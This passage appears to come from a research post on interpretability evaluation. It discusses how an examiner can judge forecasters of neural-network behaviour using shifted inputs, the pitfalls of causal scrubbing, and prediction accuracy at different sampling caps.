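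Shifted inputs come closest to answering Hubinger's objection, because they test whether knowledge carries over to new cases. Two programs can agree on every input in a test and behave differently elsewhere. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that an explanation is only as reassuring as the worst program that fits it. The examiner can start with small shifts, such as new objects in the same sentence, and move on to new templates and then new tasks. If a forecaster's error grows quickly along the way, the examiner learns how far to trust the forecaster. This works only for shifts that the examiner can think of and that someone can test.

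Predictions at several caps mainly help the examiner spot sampling. In the contest, sampling methods did well with 65,000 passes on deep networks, so losing to them at a cap that high doesn't mean a forecaster lacks insight. A cap of a few passes gives a better comparison. If someone predicts well there, the examiner can use the other three checks to find out whether they know more than a list of old results.
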